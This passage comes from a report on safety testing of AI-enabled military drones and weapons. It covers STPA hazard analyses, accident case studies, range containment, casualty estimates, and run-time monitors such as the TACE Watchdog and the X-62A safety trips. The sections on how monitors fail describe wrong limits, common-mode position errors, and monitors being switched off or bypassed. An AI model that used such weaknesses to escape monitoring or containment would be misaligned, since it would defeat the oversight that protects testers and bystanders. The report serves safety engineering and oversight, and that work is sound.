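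In the fourth step, the analysts write scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could come about. A sensor might give a false reading, a rule might be wrong for the situation, or an operator might misunderstand a display. They also look for ways a correct command might have no effect, such as when the radio link has failed. This step is the most open-ended, and newcomers can get stuck on it. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

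### An aircraft that aborts its landing

In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas work through an invented example of a drone like the X-47B, which can land itself on an aircraft carrier. The drone's software can abort a landing and go around for another attempt, a manoeuvre called a waveoff. A remote operator can override the software and force a landing. A waveoff is normally safe, but it becomes dangerous when the aircraft has too little fuel for another approach.

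The analysts first look for reasons why the software would order a waveoff with so little fuel. The aircraft does not directly measure the crosswind at the landing site, because the designers considered that measurement redundant. Instead, while the aircraft is still high up, the software estimates the crosswind from the sideslip, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the oncoming air. If the wind is strong at that height, the software calculates that the crosswind is too strong and aborts the landing at once, even if the air below is calm.

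The operator could still save the aircraft by forcing it to land, so the analysts also look for reasons the operator might not do so.

| | Landing software | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Abort the landing | Force the landing |
| Unsafe control action | Aborts when fuel is too low for another attempt | Doesn't force the landing when fuel is too low |
| Picture of the situation | The crosswind is too strong | The aircraft is about to land |
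| Available information | Sideslip measured at altitude | Low fuel and a report of acceptable wind on the ground |

The operator has good reason to expect a landing, because the ground crew reports an acceptable crosswind and the software confirms the landing. But the software does not take the crosswind into account when it confirms, and it gives no warning before it aborts. The operator may then request another landing, which the software will abort for the same reason, or may send the override too late.

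No part fails in this accident, so a search for broken components would probably miss it. To help prevent it, engineers could send the software the ground wind report, show its crosswind estimate to the operator, or make it wait for a measurement at a lower altitude. They would also have to decide when low fuel should take priority over a strong crosswind.

### The XQ-58A flights

Bowers and Thomas used the same method on a real test programme. In July 2023, agents trained in simulation by reinforcement learning flew the XQ-58A, a jet drone. It was the first flight test in which machine-learning agents controlled a drone in the largest US military class. The agents commanded the throttle, the roll rate and the g-force from pitching the nose up or down. Separate programmes had developed the agents and the aircraft.

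MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium* describes drone flights that could have endangered people, because the test environment included civil as well as restricted airspace and at least one crewed aircraft would be flying nearby to observe. The team applied STPA after the usual airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flights, in three sessions lasting four, five and two days. The first session covered only the aircraft, and the other two added the agents.

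The analysts assumed that the agent "could do anything at any time". They examined whether the aircraft's safety mechanisms and the people running the test could cope with any command it might send, and did not try to predict its behaviour. There were three layers of protection.

| Layer | Protection |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | Command limiters cut excessive commands back to a permitted range. An automatic shut-off disables the agent if the aircraft exceeds its speed or altitude limits. |
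| Agent | Developers trained the agent to stay within the limits. The agent also disables itself if it exceeds them. |
| Test procedures | The remote pilot can disable the agent at any time, and must do so if it exceeds a limit. The team also briefs its members on unsafe behaviour to expect. |

If the agent could do anything, the analysts couldn't rely on its training for safety. The only remaining safeguards were the aircraft's own mechanisms and the people, and both had weaknesses.

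The command limiters checked each value in a command, such as roll rate or g, separately. Suppose they allowed up to 90° of roll a second and up to 6 g. A command for 80° a second and 5.5 g would pass unchanged, even if the airframe could withstand only 4 g while rolling that fast. The limiters also took no account of earlier commands. An agent could roll the aircraft left, right and left again, a little harder each time, until the swings became dangerous, even though every command was within the limits. Bowers and Thomas recommended adding a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres.

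The team couldn't easily change the limits that triggered the automatic shut-off, so they could test it only by flying the aircraft to those limits. If the altitude limit is adjustable, testers can temporarily raise it from, say, 3,000 feet to 10,000 and check that the shut-off works with 7,000 feet to spare. Bowers and Thomas recommended making the limits adjustable and involving testers earlier in the design. According to MIT AeroAstro, the aircraft also needed a new protection mechanism to keep it within the speeds and altitudes cleared for the test.

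The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. A display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the agent could be out of control of the aircraft even in that mode, because it first had to request control and the aircraft's computer had to accept the request. A pilot who assumed that the agent was flying whenever the mode was on could wait for it to correct a dive when it wasn't in control. The analysts considered some of the scenarios caused by this confusion potentially catastrophic and recommended an unambiguous display of the agent's status.

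MIT AeroAstro also reports that an automatic manoeuvre meant to make the handover to the pilot safe introduced new risks. When the agent gave up control, the manoeuvre levelled the aircraft and steadied its speed before the pilot took over. The published summary doesn't describe the risks, but levelling out could, for example, put the drone on a collision course with the observing aircraft.

Safety mechanisms have contributed to accidents. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose software prevented the pilots from using reverse thrust in the air. When the aircraft landed on a very wet runway, its wheels slid over the water and didn't spin as the software required, so reverse thrust stayed off and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

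In total, the XQ-58A team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures, according to the Department of Defense. Earlier reviews had missed these issues, although nobody can say how many would have led to an accident. The large number of procedural changes also suggests that the analysis came late. The design was already fixed, so the team often had to restrict how people ran the test instead of correcting the aircraft. Bowers and Thomas call such restrictions heavy-handed and recommend using STPA during design.

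*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) looked for hazards in a proposed flight test called Have Leash before anyone had built the system. A neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft, while a run-time monitor would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside the test area. The analysis covered the commands passing between the ground station and the two aircraft.

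In one of their examples, a wingman could be at the minimum safe distance from the lead aircraft but approaching too fast to avoid a collision. A simple distance limit would not be enough, so the monitor has to take speed into account and intervene earlier. Engineers can build that in easily while the monitor is still being designed. On the XQ-58A, the team discovered a similar weakness in the command limiters after the aircraft had been built.

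### How far the analysis can be trusted

Unlike a test result, an analysis that assumes an agent could do anything remains valid after the model is retrained, provided that the new model can give no new commands and the rest of the system stays the same.

The assumption also has a drawback. For a weapon that recognises its own targets, testers must assume that the recogniser could label any object, including their own truck, a target at any moment. They can then make sure that a false identification can't hurt anyone, perhaps by flying without a live warhead. This is sensible for a first trial, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the recogniser is accurate enough for combat.

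STPA also doesn't give probabilities, so a team that finds 50 problems needs another method to judge which matter most. The Department of Defense warns that the quality of the results can vary widely with the analysts' skill and how much the people who know the system take part. Bowers and Thomas recommend setting aside at least five days and bringing the test team, operators and system specialists together in person.

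Some recent accidents involved situations that a routine analysis should have considered, although the dangerous command is always easier to find after an accident. In the public findings, none of the four accidents below is attributed to a learned component.

### Two accidents with drone boats

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the uncrewed boat's engine started. It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

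A preliminary Navy investigation found that the uncrewed boat had received an "inadvertent command" to start its engine, a Navy spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy stopped the activity for a safety review and added new procedures. It didn't answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the command to a person, but the Navy's statement doesn't support that.

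An analyst working through the four questions would soon find that the engine could start while the boat is under tow. This could happen if an operator selected the wrong boat, the software resumed an earlier task, or a delayed message arrived. The crew could guard against all three causes, without knowing which was most likely, by disconnecting the engine from its controls before attaching the tow line.

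In July 2025, during another Navy test off California, a boat built by Saronic stopped unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a moving boat built by BlackSea Technologies ran into it, rode over its deck and dropped back into the water. The unsafe control action here was a missing command, because nobody stopped the second boat in time. A test plan for several uncrewed boats should specify what the others do when one stops, and who gives the order.

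The most detailed explanation comes from an unnamed person with direct knowledge of both accidents, quoted in a Reuters report that TRT World published as *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*. This person blamed software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boat manufacturers declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats, but the pause doesn't prove that the software caused either accident.

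If the unnamed source is right, the trouble came partly from the connection between separately developed systems. Several problems in the XQ-58A programme, which had a similar arrangement, also arose in the connection between the agent and the aircraft. A control diagram should show every message that crosses such a connection and what each side does if a message is late or missing.

*US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (OECD, 2025) lists the events as AI incidents because the boats navigate and make decisions autonomously. That is a reasonable way to sort news reports, but software can navigate a boat without machine learning. The public evidence doesn't show whether either boat had a learned component or whether such a component failed.

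Mistakes with these boats, such as an unexpected engine start, could soon be far more dangerous because the boats may carry warheads. In July 2026, the Navy put an explosive warhead on a BlackSea boat of the type involved in the collision and drove it into a decommissioned warship, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026).

### The YFQ-42A crash

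On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter built for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) says a safety review traced the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software after a joint review with the Air Force, and flights resumed by 21 May.

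The new autopilot had made only about 43 flights, David Alexander, president of the company's aircraft division, told Trimble (2026) in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. He compared it with the standard autopilot on the company's slower drones, which had flown almost 700,000 missions. Even 43 flights without a crash would have been compatible with a crash rate of up to 6.7% per flight, by the same calculation testers use for error-free runs.

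Trimble describes it as a nonlinear inversion autopilot. This kind of autopilot uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to work out which control movements will produce the desired motion. If the weight or balance in that model (the "process model" in STPA terms) is wrong, the autopilot can give a dangerous command even though every sensor and motor works. Neither the company nor Alexander mentioned a trained model, and Alexander's description suggests that engineers wrote the control laws.

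Weight and balance affect the flight of any aircraft, so an analysis should have included a scenario in which the autopilot had the wrong values. The team could then have decided who would check the values before take-off and how the autopilot should respond if the aircraft didn't move as predicted. General Atomics hasn't said how the miscalculation arose, so it isn't clear whether a check before take-off would have caught it.

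### The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. Lekota, then defence minister, told parliament that eight guns stood 20 metres apart, all pointing the same way (Lekota 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). The gun at the far right stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while the others continued. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired a burst along the line of guns.

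Some early reports speculated about a computer fault. The subheading of The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) raised the possibility of a software glitch. The official board of inquiry found a mechanical cause. According to Semono's *Lekota* (2008), a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turned the gun had broken. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) reports that the board and the police ruled out both software and human negligence.

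This accident is a good reason to keep the older methods. A list of component failures should have included a broken connection in the mechanism that aimed the gun. But the list alone wouldn't have shown how many people such a failure could kill, because that depended on the positions of the guns and on the decision to keep firing during a repair.

Analysts using STPA would start with the hazard that a loaded gun can turn towards people. They would then examine the order to resume firing after a repair, which is dangerous if nobody has confirmed that the gun will stay on target. The gun's computer could keep it within preset boundaries, but only in electric mode. That day the guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in place. The analysts would therefore have to ask what would stop the gun from turning if the clamp was loose or the mechanism broke.

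Richard Young, the head of a South African defence technology company, thought mechanical stops would have limited the swing and cut power to the mounting. He told Engelbrecht that the stops seemed not to have been in place and blamed negligence, which contradicted the official finding. Young wasn't part of the inquiry, and outsiders had little evidence to settle the disagreement. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* records an opposition politician's later demand that the government publish its completed report.

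A control diagram can also include the manufacturer, which sends maintenance instructions to an army and needs reports of faults in return. Before the Lohatla accident, a pin had broken on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer hadn't told South Africa or supplied the necessary maintenance information. Investigators later found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns, so a warning followed by an inspection might well have revealed the problem before the exercise. The board recommended redesigning the guns and repeating their operational testing before the army accepted them back into service.

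## Protecting testers and bystanders during the trial

After a hazard analysis shows which commands could hurt people, the test team must arrange the trial so that even a dangerous command does no harm. The team keeps people away from places the weapon could reach and fits equipment that can stop it. In a crewed aircraft, the pilot also helps protect people, for example by turning away from a village. The Department of Defense points out that when a system acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

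### Setting the hazard area

The hazard area is the ground, sea or air that a system or its debris could reach if control fails. For an unguided rocket, planners start with the intended path and calculate where the rocket would land if, say, a fin jammed or the motor stopped early. These landing points usually form a band around the path.

That method is hard to justify for a learned controller, which could turn an aircraft in any direction even when every part is working normally. Planners have to start with everywhere the aircraft could physically go. A jet drone flying at 250 metres a second with half an hour of fuel could end up 450 kilometres away. Few ranges could clear so much space, so planners need a dependable way to stop the drone. The size of the hazard area then depends on how long it takes to stop it.

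Suppose the drone violates a limit, a safety officer takes two seconds to decide to shut it off, and the equipment takes two more to respond. At 250 metres per second, the drone travels 1,000 metres in those four seconds, and it is still in the air. If the shut-off removes all lift at a height of 3,000 metres, the drone takes about 25 seconds to fall and could travel another 6.2 kilometres, though air resistance would reduce this distance. If the engine stops but the wings still work, a drone that glides eight metres for every metre of height it loses could travel 24 kilometres.

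Testers would usually prefer to turn the drone back before they have to destroy it. At 250 metres a second, a level turn at 4 g has a radius of about 1.6 kilometres, so a drone flying straight at the boundary needs that much more room. Planners can add up these distances, working inwards from the edge of the range.

| Allowance | Distance |
|---|---|
| Fall after shut-off | 6.2 km |
| Delay before shut-off | 1.0 km |
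| Turn back towards the range | 1.6 km |
| Delay before the turn | 1.0 km |
| Total | 9.8 km |

On a range 30 kilometres wide, these allowances on both sides leave a strip about 10 kilometres wide for the trial. At half the speed, the strip would be about 21 kilometres wide, which is one reason to fly slowly at first.

The main American criteria for drone trials are in *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), published by the Range Commanders Council, which develops common standards for the country's test ranges. One way to meet the criteria is containment, which means keeping the whole hazard inside an area without people. The range has to verify that the area is empty, for instance with a fence or surveillance. It can also reserve the airspace for aircraft taking part in the trial. Everyone involved then needs a plan for events such as a lost control link, an intruding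 aircraft or a drone that flies off by itself.

The criteria also cover unidentified hazards, which are more likely in a test vehicle with few flight hours. The range can prepare for unexpected behaviour or drop the riskiest parts of the trial. If it does neither, the responsible official has to accept the risk of specific outcomes. For a vehicle with a learned controller, the outcomes the official considers should include the vehicle flying at full speed towards the nearest people.

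### Calculating expected casualties

If the range can't contain the hazard, planners estimate expected casualties, the average number of people a trial would kill or seriously injure if the range repeated it many times. A simple version of the calculation is

expected casualties = chance of escape × lethal area × population density

Suppose the drone has a 0.001 chance of escaping during each run, a crash would be lethal over 500 square metres, and the surrounding land has 10 people per square kilometre. Since 500 square metres is 0.0005 square kilometres, a crash would hit 0.005 people on average. Expected casualties are therefore 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.000005 per run, or one casualty in 200,000 runs. A full calculation would use a larger area, because people outside the lethal area could still suffer serious injuries.

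Whether this is acceptable depends on which standard applies. The 2018 criteria cover drones. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023) covers rockets, guided missiles and artillery, and explicitly excludes drones.

| People at risk | Drone limit | Missile limit |
|---|---|---|
| The public as a whole | Less than 0.000001 expected casualties per flight hour | 0.0001 expected casualties per mission |
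| One member of the public | No separate figure | 0.000001 chance of becoming a casualty per mission |
| Mission staff as a whole | No separate figure | 0.0003 expected casualties per mission |
| One member of the mission staff | No separate figure | 0.00001 chance of becoming a casualty per mission |

The missile standard allows more risk to staff than to the public because staff have accepted a hazardous job and know about the trial, while the public has not agreed to take part.

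The expected casualties in the example are only a twentieth of the missile limit for the public. But if each run lasts two minutes, 30 runs make one flight hour, and the expected casualties come to 0.00015 per flight hour, which is 150 times the drone limit. A run would have to last more than five hours to meet the drone limit.

Neither document has a category for an attack drone, which cruises like an aircraft and strikes like a missile. Whether a programme passes could therefore depend on how the range classifies its weapon. It seems safer to calculate both figures and explain any large difference to the range commander.

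Even the missile limit can be hard to meet over a long trial. For ranges that measure annual risk, the council also recommends at most 0.003 expected public casualties a year. At 0.000005 expected casualties per run, the example would reach that figure after 600 runs. The plan that allows two errors in 628 runs would exceed it even if the range did no other work that year.

Both documents are advisory, and a commander can accept a higher risk if the mission warrants it and the range records the decision. The limits have a long history. Keese and Barton report in *Risk Assessment and Its Application to Flight Safety Analysis* that Sandia National Laboratories, which develops American nuclear weapons, had long allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance of a casualty among people not taking part in a test.

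### Why the chance of escape is the weak number

Planners can estimate the lethal area from the drone's size and speed, and they can count the people living nearby. They have much less evidence for the chance of escape, which depends on how often the learned component directs the drone out of the test area and how often every safeguard then fails. A newly trained model has no flight record from which to estimate this.

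A cautious planner can assume that the drone tries to leave on every run, so the chance of escape depends only on the safeguards. An older American rule for rocket launches (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) required flight safety systems to have a predicted reliability of 0.999, at 95% confidence. A system that barely met this rule could fail once in a thousand attempts, which matches the 0.001 in the example.

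But engineers predict such a figure largely from the reliability of components, and it doesn't account for a boundary in the wrong place or a safety officer who hesitates. To demonstrate a failure rate of 0.001 directly, testers would need 2,995 trials in which the drone tried to escape and the safeguards stopped it every time.

To bring the two-minute run within the drone limit through better safeguards alone, engineers would have to cut the chance of escape to about one in 150,000. Demonstrating that would take about 450,000 trials without a failure. Moving the trial to land with one person per 15 square kilometres, instead of 150 people in the same area, would reduce the calculated risk by the same amount, and a survey could confirm the population density. Planners should therefore look for emptier land before they rely on a very small calculated chance of escape.

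For rocket launches, the Range Commanders Council warns that the 90% confidence bounds on calculated risk can span several orders of magnitude. It still lets ranges ignore this uncertainty when the estimate is below a third of the main limit for collective risk. The example would qualify under the missile limit, but ignoring the uncertainty seems unwise for a new learned controller, because expected casualties would reach the limit if the true chance of escape were 0.02.

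The calculation also assumes that where the drone comes down does not depend on where people are. That is reasonable for a broken rocket but not for a weapon that searches for vehicles. If an escaped drone attacks a car with two people in it, that escape causes 2 casualties, 400 times the average of 0.005. Safeguards should therefore disable the drone's ability to attack as soon as it violates a limit, without waiting to see whether it turns back.

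### Keeping the weapon itself harmless

Early trials can replace live weapons with simulated releases, in which nothing leaves the aircraft. The software records the command to attack, and a computer calculates where the weapon would have gone. This is enough to test whether the learned component chose the right target.

An inert weapon has the weight and shape of a real one but no explosive, so testers can check how it separates from the aircraft and flies. Its impact can still kill, because a 100-kilogram inert bomb moving at 250 metres a second has about 3.1 million joules of kinetic energy, roughly what 750 grams of TNT releases.

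Live weapons need an arming interlock, a device that blocks firing until a separate condition is met. For example, a gun's firing circuit might pass through two switches. The safety officer closes one, and the other closes only while the gun points into an empty sector. The learned component can send a fire command at any time, but no current reaches the gun unless both switches are closed.

The interlock has to be outside the learned component's control. If the same software both chose the target and reported where the gun was pointing, one error could defeat the interlock. Physical separation is better still. On the Navy ferry flight, a live missile replaced a dummy by mistake, which couldn't have happened if the live missiles had stayed on the ground.

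### Boundaries and flight termination

A geofence is a geographic boundary that software compares with the system's position. A geofence can keep the system inside an area or out of places such as a control building or fuel store. It can also move, for example with a crewed aircraft flying nearby.

Many drones fly home automatically if they lose the control link. The Range Commanders Council tells ranges to verify that the route home stays inside the assigned airspace, because a straight line could cross a road or an occupied building. It also asks for evidence that the automatic return works, including a hazard analysis of its software.

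The last resort is flight termination equipment, which ends the flight in a controlled way, for example by stopping the engine and forcing the drone to fall steeply. It should have its own power supply and radio receiver so that it still works if the drone's main computer fails. The American requirements are in the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025). Other countries use them too. For example, SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process* applies an earlier edition, with minor changes, at Sweden's Esrange Space Center.

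Designers must decide what happens if the termination system loses its radio signal. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Air Vehicles Rationale and Methodology Supplement* (2001) describes a fail-safe system as one that acts when power or the signal is lost. Jamming can't keep a dangerous drone in the air if it has such a system, but a brief radio fault could destroy a working one. Range staff need to monitor for interference and may need to allow a short delay before termination, which enlarges the hazard area.

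Termination can also endanger people, because the wreckage has to land somewhere. If a drone is over a village, forcing it down may be more dangerous than letting it fly on to open ground. Under the council's missile standard, ranges are to check that their termination rules don't create unacceptable risks.

### The TACE monitor

Terminating a flight is expensive because it can destroy the aircraft, so testers also use run-time monitors, which can take control earlier and save it. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University developed one as part of TACE (Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments).

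Without TACE, the autonomy software sends commands such as the next point on the route straight to the autopilot. TACE's monitor, called the Watchdog, sits between them. Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues (2018), in *Taming the Terminator*, describe how it works:

1. The Watchdog receives the aircraft's position, speed and other measurements.
2. It compares them with limits that the test director set before the flight.
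3. While the aircraft stays within the limits, the autonomy software controls it.
4. If the aircraft violates a limit, the Watchdog cuts off the autonomy software and gives the autopilot its own commands, such as flying to a safe point and circling there.
5. The test director decides whether to resume the run, change it or end it.

The Watchdog works regardless of why the learned component gave a command. It runs on the aircraft, so it keeps working if the radio link fails. Operators also have a separate link for flying the aircraft themselves.

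TACE also supports live, virtual and constructive testing by sending the autonomy software simulated objects, such as a truck to follow or an aircraft to fly beside. The simulated data must not hide real objects from the monitor.

*Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) describes the first flight tests, at the US Army's Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland. The team deliberately provoked a small drone into breaking its limits, which included boundaries, minimum distances from other vehicles and a maximum bank angle. They conclude that TACE can prevent unsafe actions and call the result "guaranteed safe testing". The paper doesn't report how many violations they provoked or how often the Watchdog responded correctly, so it supports the claim that TACE can prevent unsafe actions better than the claim that it guarantees safety.

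Later tests at Edwards Air Force Base in California used Lynx drones, which a person can launch by hand. In one scenario, two of them searched for a simulated ground vehicle. When one found it, the other flew over to help and came too close, so the Watchdog sent them to different waiting points. The ten scenarios also covered lost radio links, steep banking and forbidden areas. The Watchdog had its own processor, so a fault in the autonomy software couldn't stop it from running. Thuloweit's *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test* describes a three-day test at Edwards in which TACE turned a Lynx around as it approached a virtual border.

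In July 2023, engineers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida programmed an Osprey MK III drone to fly out of its permitted area. According to Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?*, the Watchdog, a monitor separate from the autonomy software, sent it back every time. The autonomy software was following the route across the boundary when the Watchdog intervened, although the article credits the drone's AI with making the right decision.

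The Eglin test consisted of five flights totalling 2.7 hours. If each flight counts as one trial, five successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The tests at all three sites show that the design can work on small drones, but there were far too few to show that the chance of escape is as low as 0.001. A fast jet would also travel much further than a small drone while the monitor reacted. The Air Force has continued with the design, and Johns Hopkins APL's *Runtime Safety Assurance for AFWERX Autonomy Prime* describes plans to use TACE on test aircraft in another Air Force programme.

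### The X-62A's safety limits

The X-62A, the modified F-16 that flew the Have Remy and Air Combat Evolution agents, has a much older monitor. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that engineers first showed that it worked in the late 1990s. The monitor checks more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, it disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board. The Air Force upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run learned models but left these "safety trips" unchanged.

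The safety trips let the team fly unproven agents without first showing that every command would be safe. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, says the tests were all "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than flying a normal F-16. Gray was also a safety pilot in the project, so his judgement isn't independent, but the monitor had been in use for more than two decades, and there is similar evidence for few new drones.

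A safety pilot can respond to problems that the limits don't cover, such as an unexpected aircraft nearby, but the trial then puts a crew at risk. The pilot also needs enough height and time to recover the aircraft, so the monitor has to act well before a crash becomes unavoidable.

### How monitors fail

A monitor can work as designed and still fail to protect people because its limits are wrong. If it reacts only when a drone crosses the boundary and takes four seconds to respond, a drone flying at 250 metres a second will travel a kilometre past the boundary in that time. Limits that are right for individual quantities may also allow dangerous combinations of them, as the XQ-58A's command limiters did.

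The rules for responding can contain errors too. An early version of the Watchdog used a state machine, a program that moves between listed states such as "testing" and "boundary violation". *Exploring Novel Approaches to the TACE Watchdog* (Lowman and Van Besien, 2017) reports that in early testing the program once had no active state, and the simulated aircraft drifted. The method came from spacecraft, where designers expected at most one fault at a time, but a drone may be near a boundary and near another aircraft at the same time.

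Lowman and Van Besien designed a version that could recognise several violations at once and respond to the most urgent first. In a deliberately hard simulation, one aircraft chased another, which had to evade it while staying inside a boundary. Both aircraft repeatedly crossed the boundary and came back. A test range that cleared people only from the area inside the boundary would have left those outside it exposed.

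The new version repeated its checks about once a second. A drone flying at 250 metres a second covers about 250 metres between checks, so planners have to allow for this delay when they set the hazard area.

The researchers also proposed formal verification, in which a computer proves that a set of rules has a required property. Checking that at least one state is always active, for example, would have caught the fault that left the simulated aircraft adrift. Verification wouldn't show whether someone had entered the right boundary or whether the position data was correct.

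Incorrect position data can defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose the monitor fails in one escape attempt out of 100 and the termination system in one out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in one attempt out of 100,000. But if both systems rely on a satellite receiver that gives a false position in one attempt out of 2,000, the combined failure rate can't be much lower than one in 2,000, which is about 50 times the rate for independent failures. Putting the two systems on separate processors wouldn't help. The range should track the drone with its own radar or cameras and give the safety officer that information directly.

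False trips are also a problem because they may lead people to switch the monitor off. If a monitor checks its limits once a second and each check has a one-in-10,000 chance of a false trip, a one-hour flight has about a 30% chance of at least one. Sandboxx describes how some F-16 pilots disabled a system that prevents crashes into the ground because it kept pulling the aircraft up unnecessarily. Engineers later improved the system, and pilots became more familiar with it.

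Even when a safety cutoff trips correctly, it complicates the test results, because nobody sees what the learned component would have done next. If difficult runs are more likely to end early, the success rate among completed runs will overstate how well the system performs. Testers should report trips as a separate result and investigate each one.

The handover can be dangerous. Gray told The Air Current that a safety trip in the X-62A can be "disconcerting", because the aircraft still seems to be in trouble at first and recovers slowly. A pilot who takes the controls too soon could interfere with the recovery, but always waiting could mean missing a real failure, so crews need to practise the handover in a simulator. Testers also have to check where the automatic recovery sends the aircraft.

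### Should uncrewed systems have different safety rules?

*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report by Josh Wallin for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends broadening test safety policies to account for how AI-enabled and autonomous systems differ from older ones. It argues that this would make testing more efficient because the risk to human life is different when nobody is on board, though losing a large system could still be costly and disrupt operations.

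There is a good case for relaxing safety rules for cheap drones where those rules exist to protect a crew or an expensive aircraft. If a cheap drone crashes in an empty desert, the programme loses some money and may learn about a fault that simulation missed. Requiring the same caution as for a crewed fighter could delay that lesson until the design is harder to change, and could leave testers with too few live runs.

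Removing the pilot does not make a crash safer for people on the ground, and may make it more dangerous because nobody on board can steer the aircraft away from them. Drones can also be worse than piloted aircraft at seeing and avoiding other aircraft. Trials often put people close to the system, such as the captain whose support boat capsized in California. The Range Commanders Council therefore requires that a drone trial be no riskier than a trial of a piloted aircraft.

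The two positions can be reconciled. The council's drone criteria mainly protect people, valuable property and other aircraft, and they already allow flights over empty land if the range can contain the hazard. A programme could take more risks with its own drones there while keeping the existing casualty limits. Any wider relaxation should wait for better evidence about how likely a drone is to escape, since a lower risk to the crew does not improve that estimate.

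### Ranges and company access

A range needs suitable equipment as well as empty land. A report from the Pentagon's independent testing office, covered by Inside Defense in 2023, found that no national range was ready to test complete autonomous or AI systems realistically. As a result, testers turned to portable test kits.

The same year, Eglin opened a proving ground for autonomy and AI, a joint project of the Air Force's innovation arm and the Pentagon's digital and AI office. The Osprey flights were the proving ground's first major experiment. At Edwards, the test team wanted to use TACE to evaluate unfamiliar software from outside companies. A common monitor could make access easier for these companies, because the range could approve the aircraft and its safeguards once and then try different companies' software on it. The range would still have to check that each new program couldn't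 bypass the monitor.

Safety rules can differ between ranges. Most of the range safety regulation that the U.S. Army and Marine Corps share doesn't apply to development test ranges, although its airspace and water traffic requirements do. Those ranges have to set their own standards for protecting life and property. A company that moves a trial to another range may therefore need a new hazard area and a different termination system, even if its drone hasn't changed.

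## Checking that the system chose the correct target

Once a range can run a live trial safely, testers can check whether the weapon attacks the right object. A direct hit shows that the weapon's guidance worked, but not that it selected the right target. A trial tests selection only if the weapon can fail by choosing the wrong object.

Suppose that, in a test, a drone flies over a bare stretch of desert with one tank on it and destroys the tank. A program that recognised tanks well would do this, but so would one that attacked the warmest object in view, the largest one, or anything that wasn't sand. Repeating the test 50 times wouldn't distinguish between these programs, because they would all succeed every time.

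A successful test is stronger evidence that the drone can recognise its target when it could have attacked something else. With four other vehicles near the tank, a drone that chose at random would pick the tank one time in five, and would do so in all ten of ten runs about once in ten million attempts. But a poor recogniser rarely chooses at random. If the tank is always the largest vehicle in the scene, a drone that simply attacks the largest vehicle will pass every run. Testers therefore need non-targets that expose such shortcuts, like a bus bigger than the tank or a truck with a hotter engine.

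### Designing the scenes

A trial of selection needs several kinds of scene, because a weapon can choose badly in several ways.

| Scene | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| A valid target among civilian vehicles | The weapon attacks a bus or a fuel truck |
| A valid target near a decoy | The weapon attacks an inflatable tank |
| A valid target near friendly forces | The weapon attacks a friendly vehicle |
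| A valid target near a wreck | The weapon attacks a tank that is already out of action |
| Non-targets only | The weapon attacks anything at all |
| A target that stops being valid during the run | The weapon fails to break off |

Testers should report attacks on decoys separately from attacks on civilian targets such as buses. Both are wrong engagements, but a programme might fairly often accept a wasted weapon and hardly ever accept civilian deaths.

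Friendly vehicles are especially hard to distinguish from targets when both sides use the same type of vehicle. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, and a recogniser could not identify a tank's side from its shape alone. The weapon then needs other information, such as painted markings, a radio transponder or a map of where friendly units are. Testers have to test the weapon when that information is correct, when it is out of date and when it is missing.

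Runs with no valid target are easy to leave out of a test, because weapons are normally sent out to find one. But a searching drone will often arrive after the enemy has left. If nearly all its training images contained a target, it may select whichever object in view looks most like one. The American manual on operational testing of AI systems tells testers to measure how often a system performs unintended tasks, and testing a weapon on scenes with no valid target is a direct way to do that.

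Test runs should last as long as a real search. If a drone has a 1% chance of starting a wrong attack in each minute over a town, a two-minute run has about a 2% chance of showing the problem. In a half-hour search, the chance of a wrong attack is about 26%.

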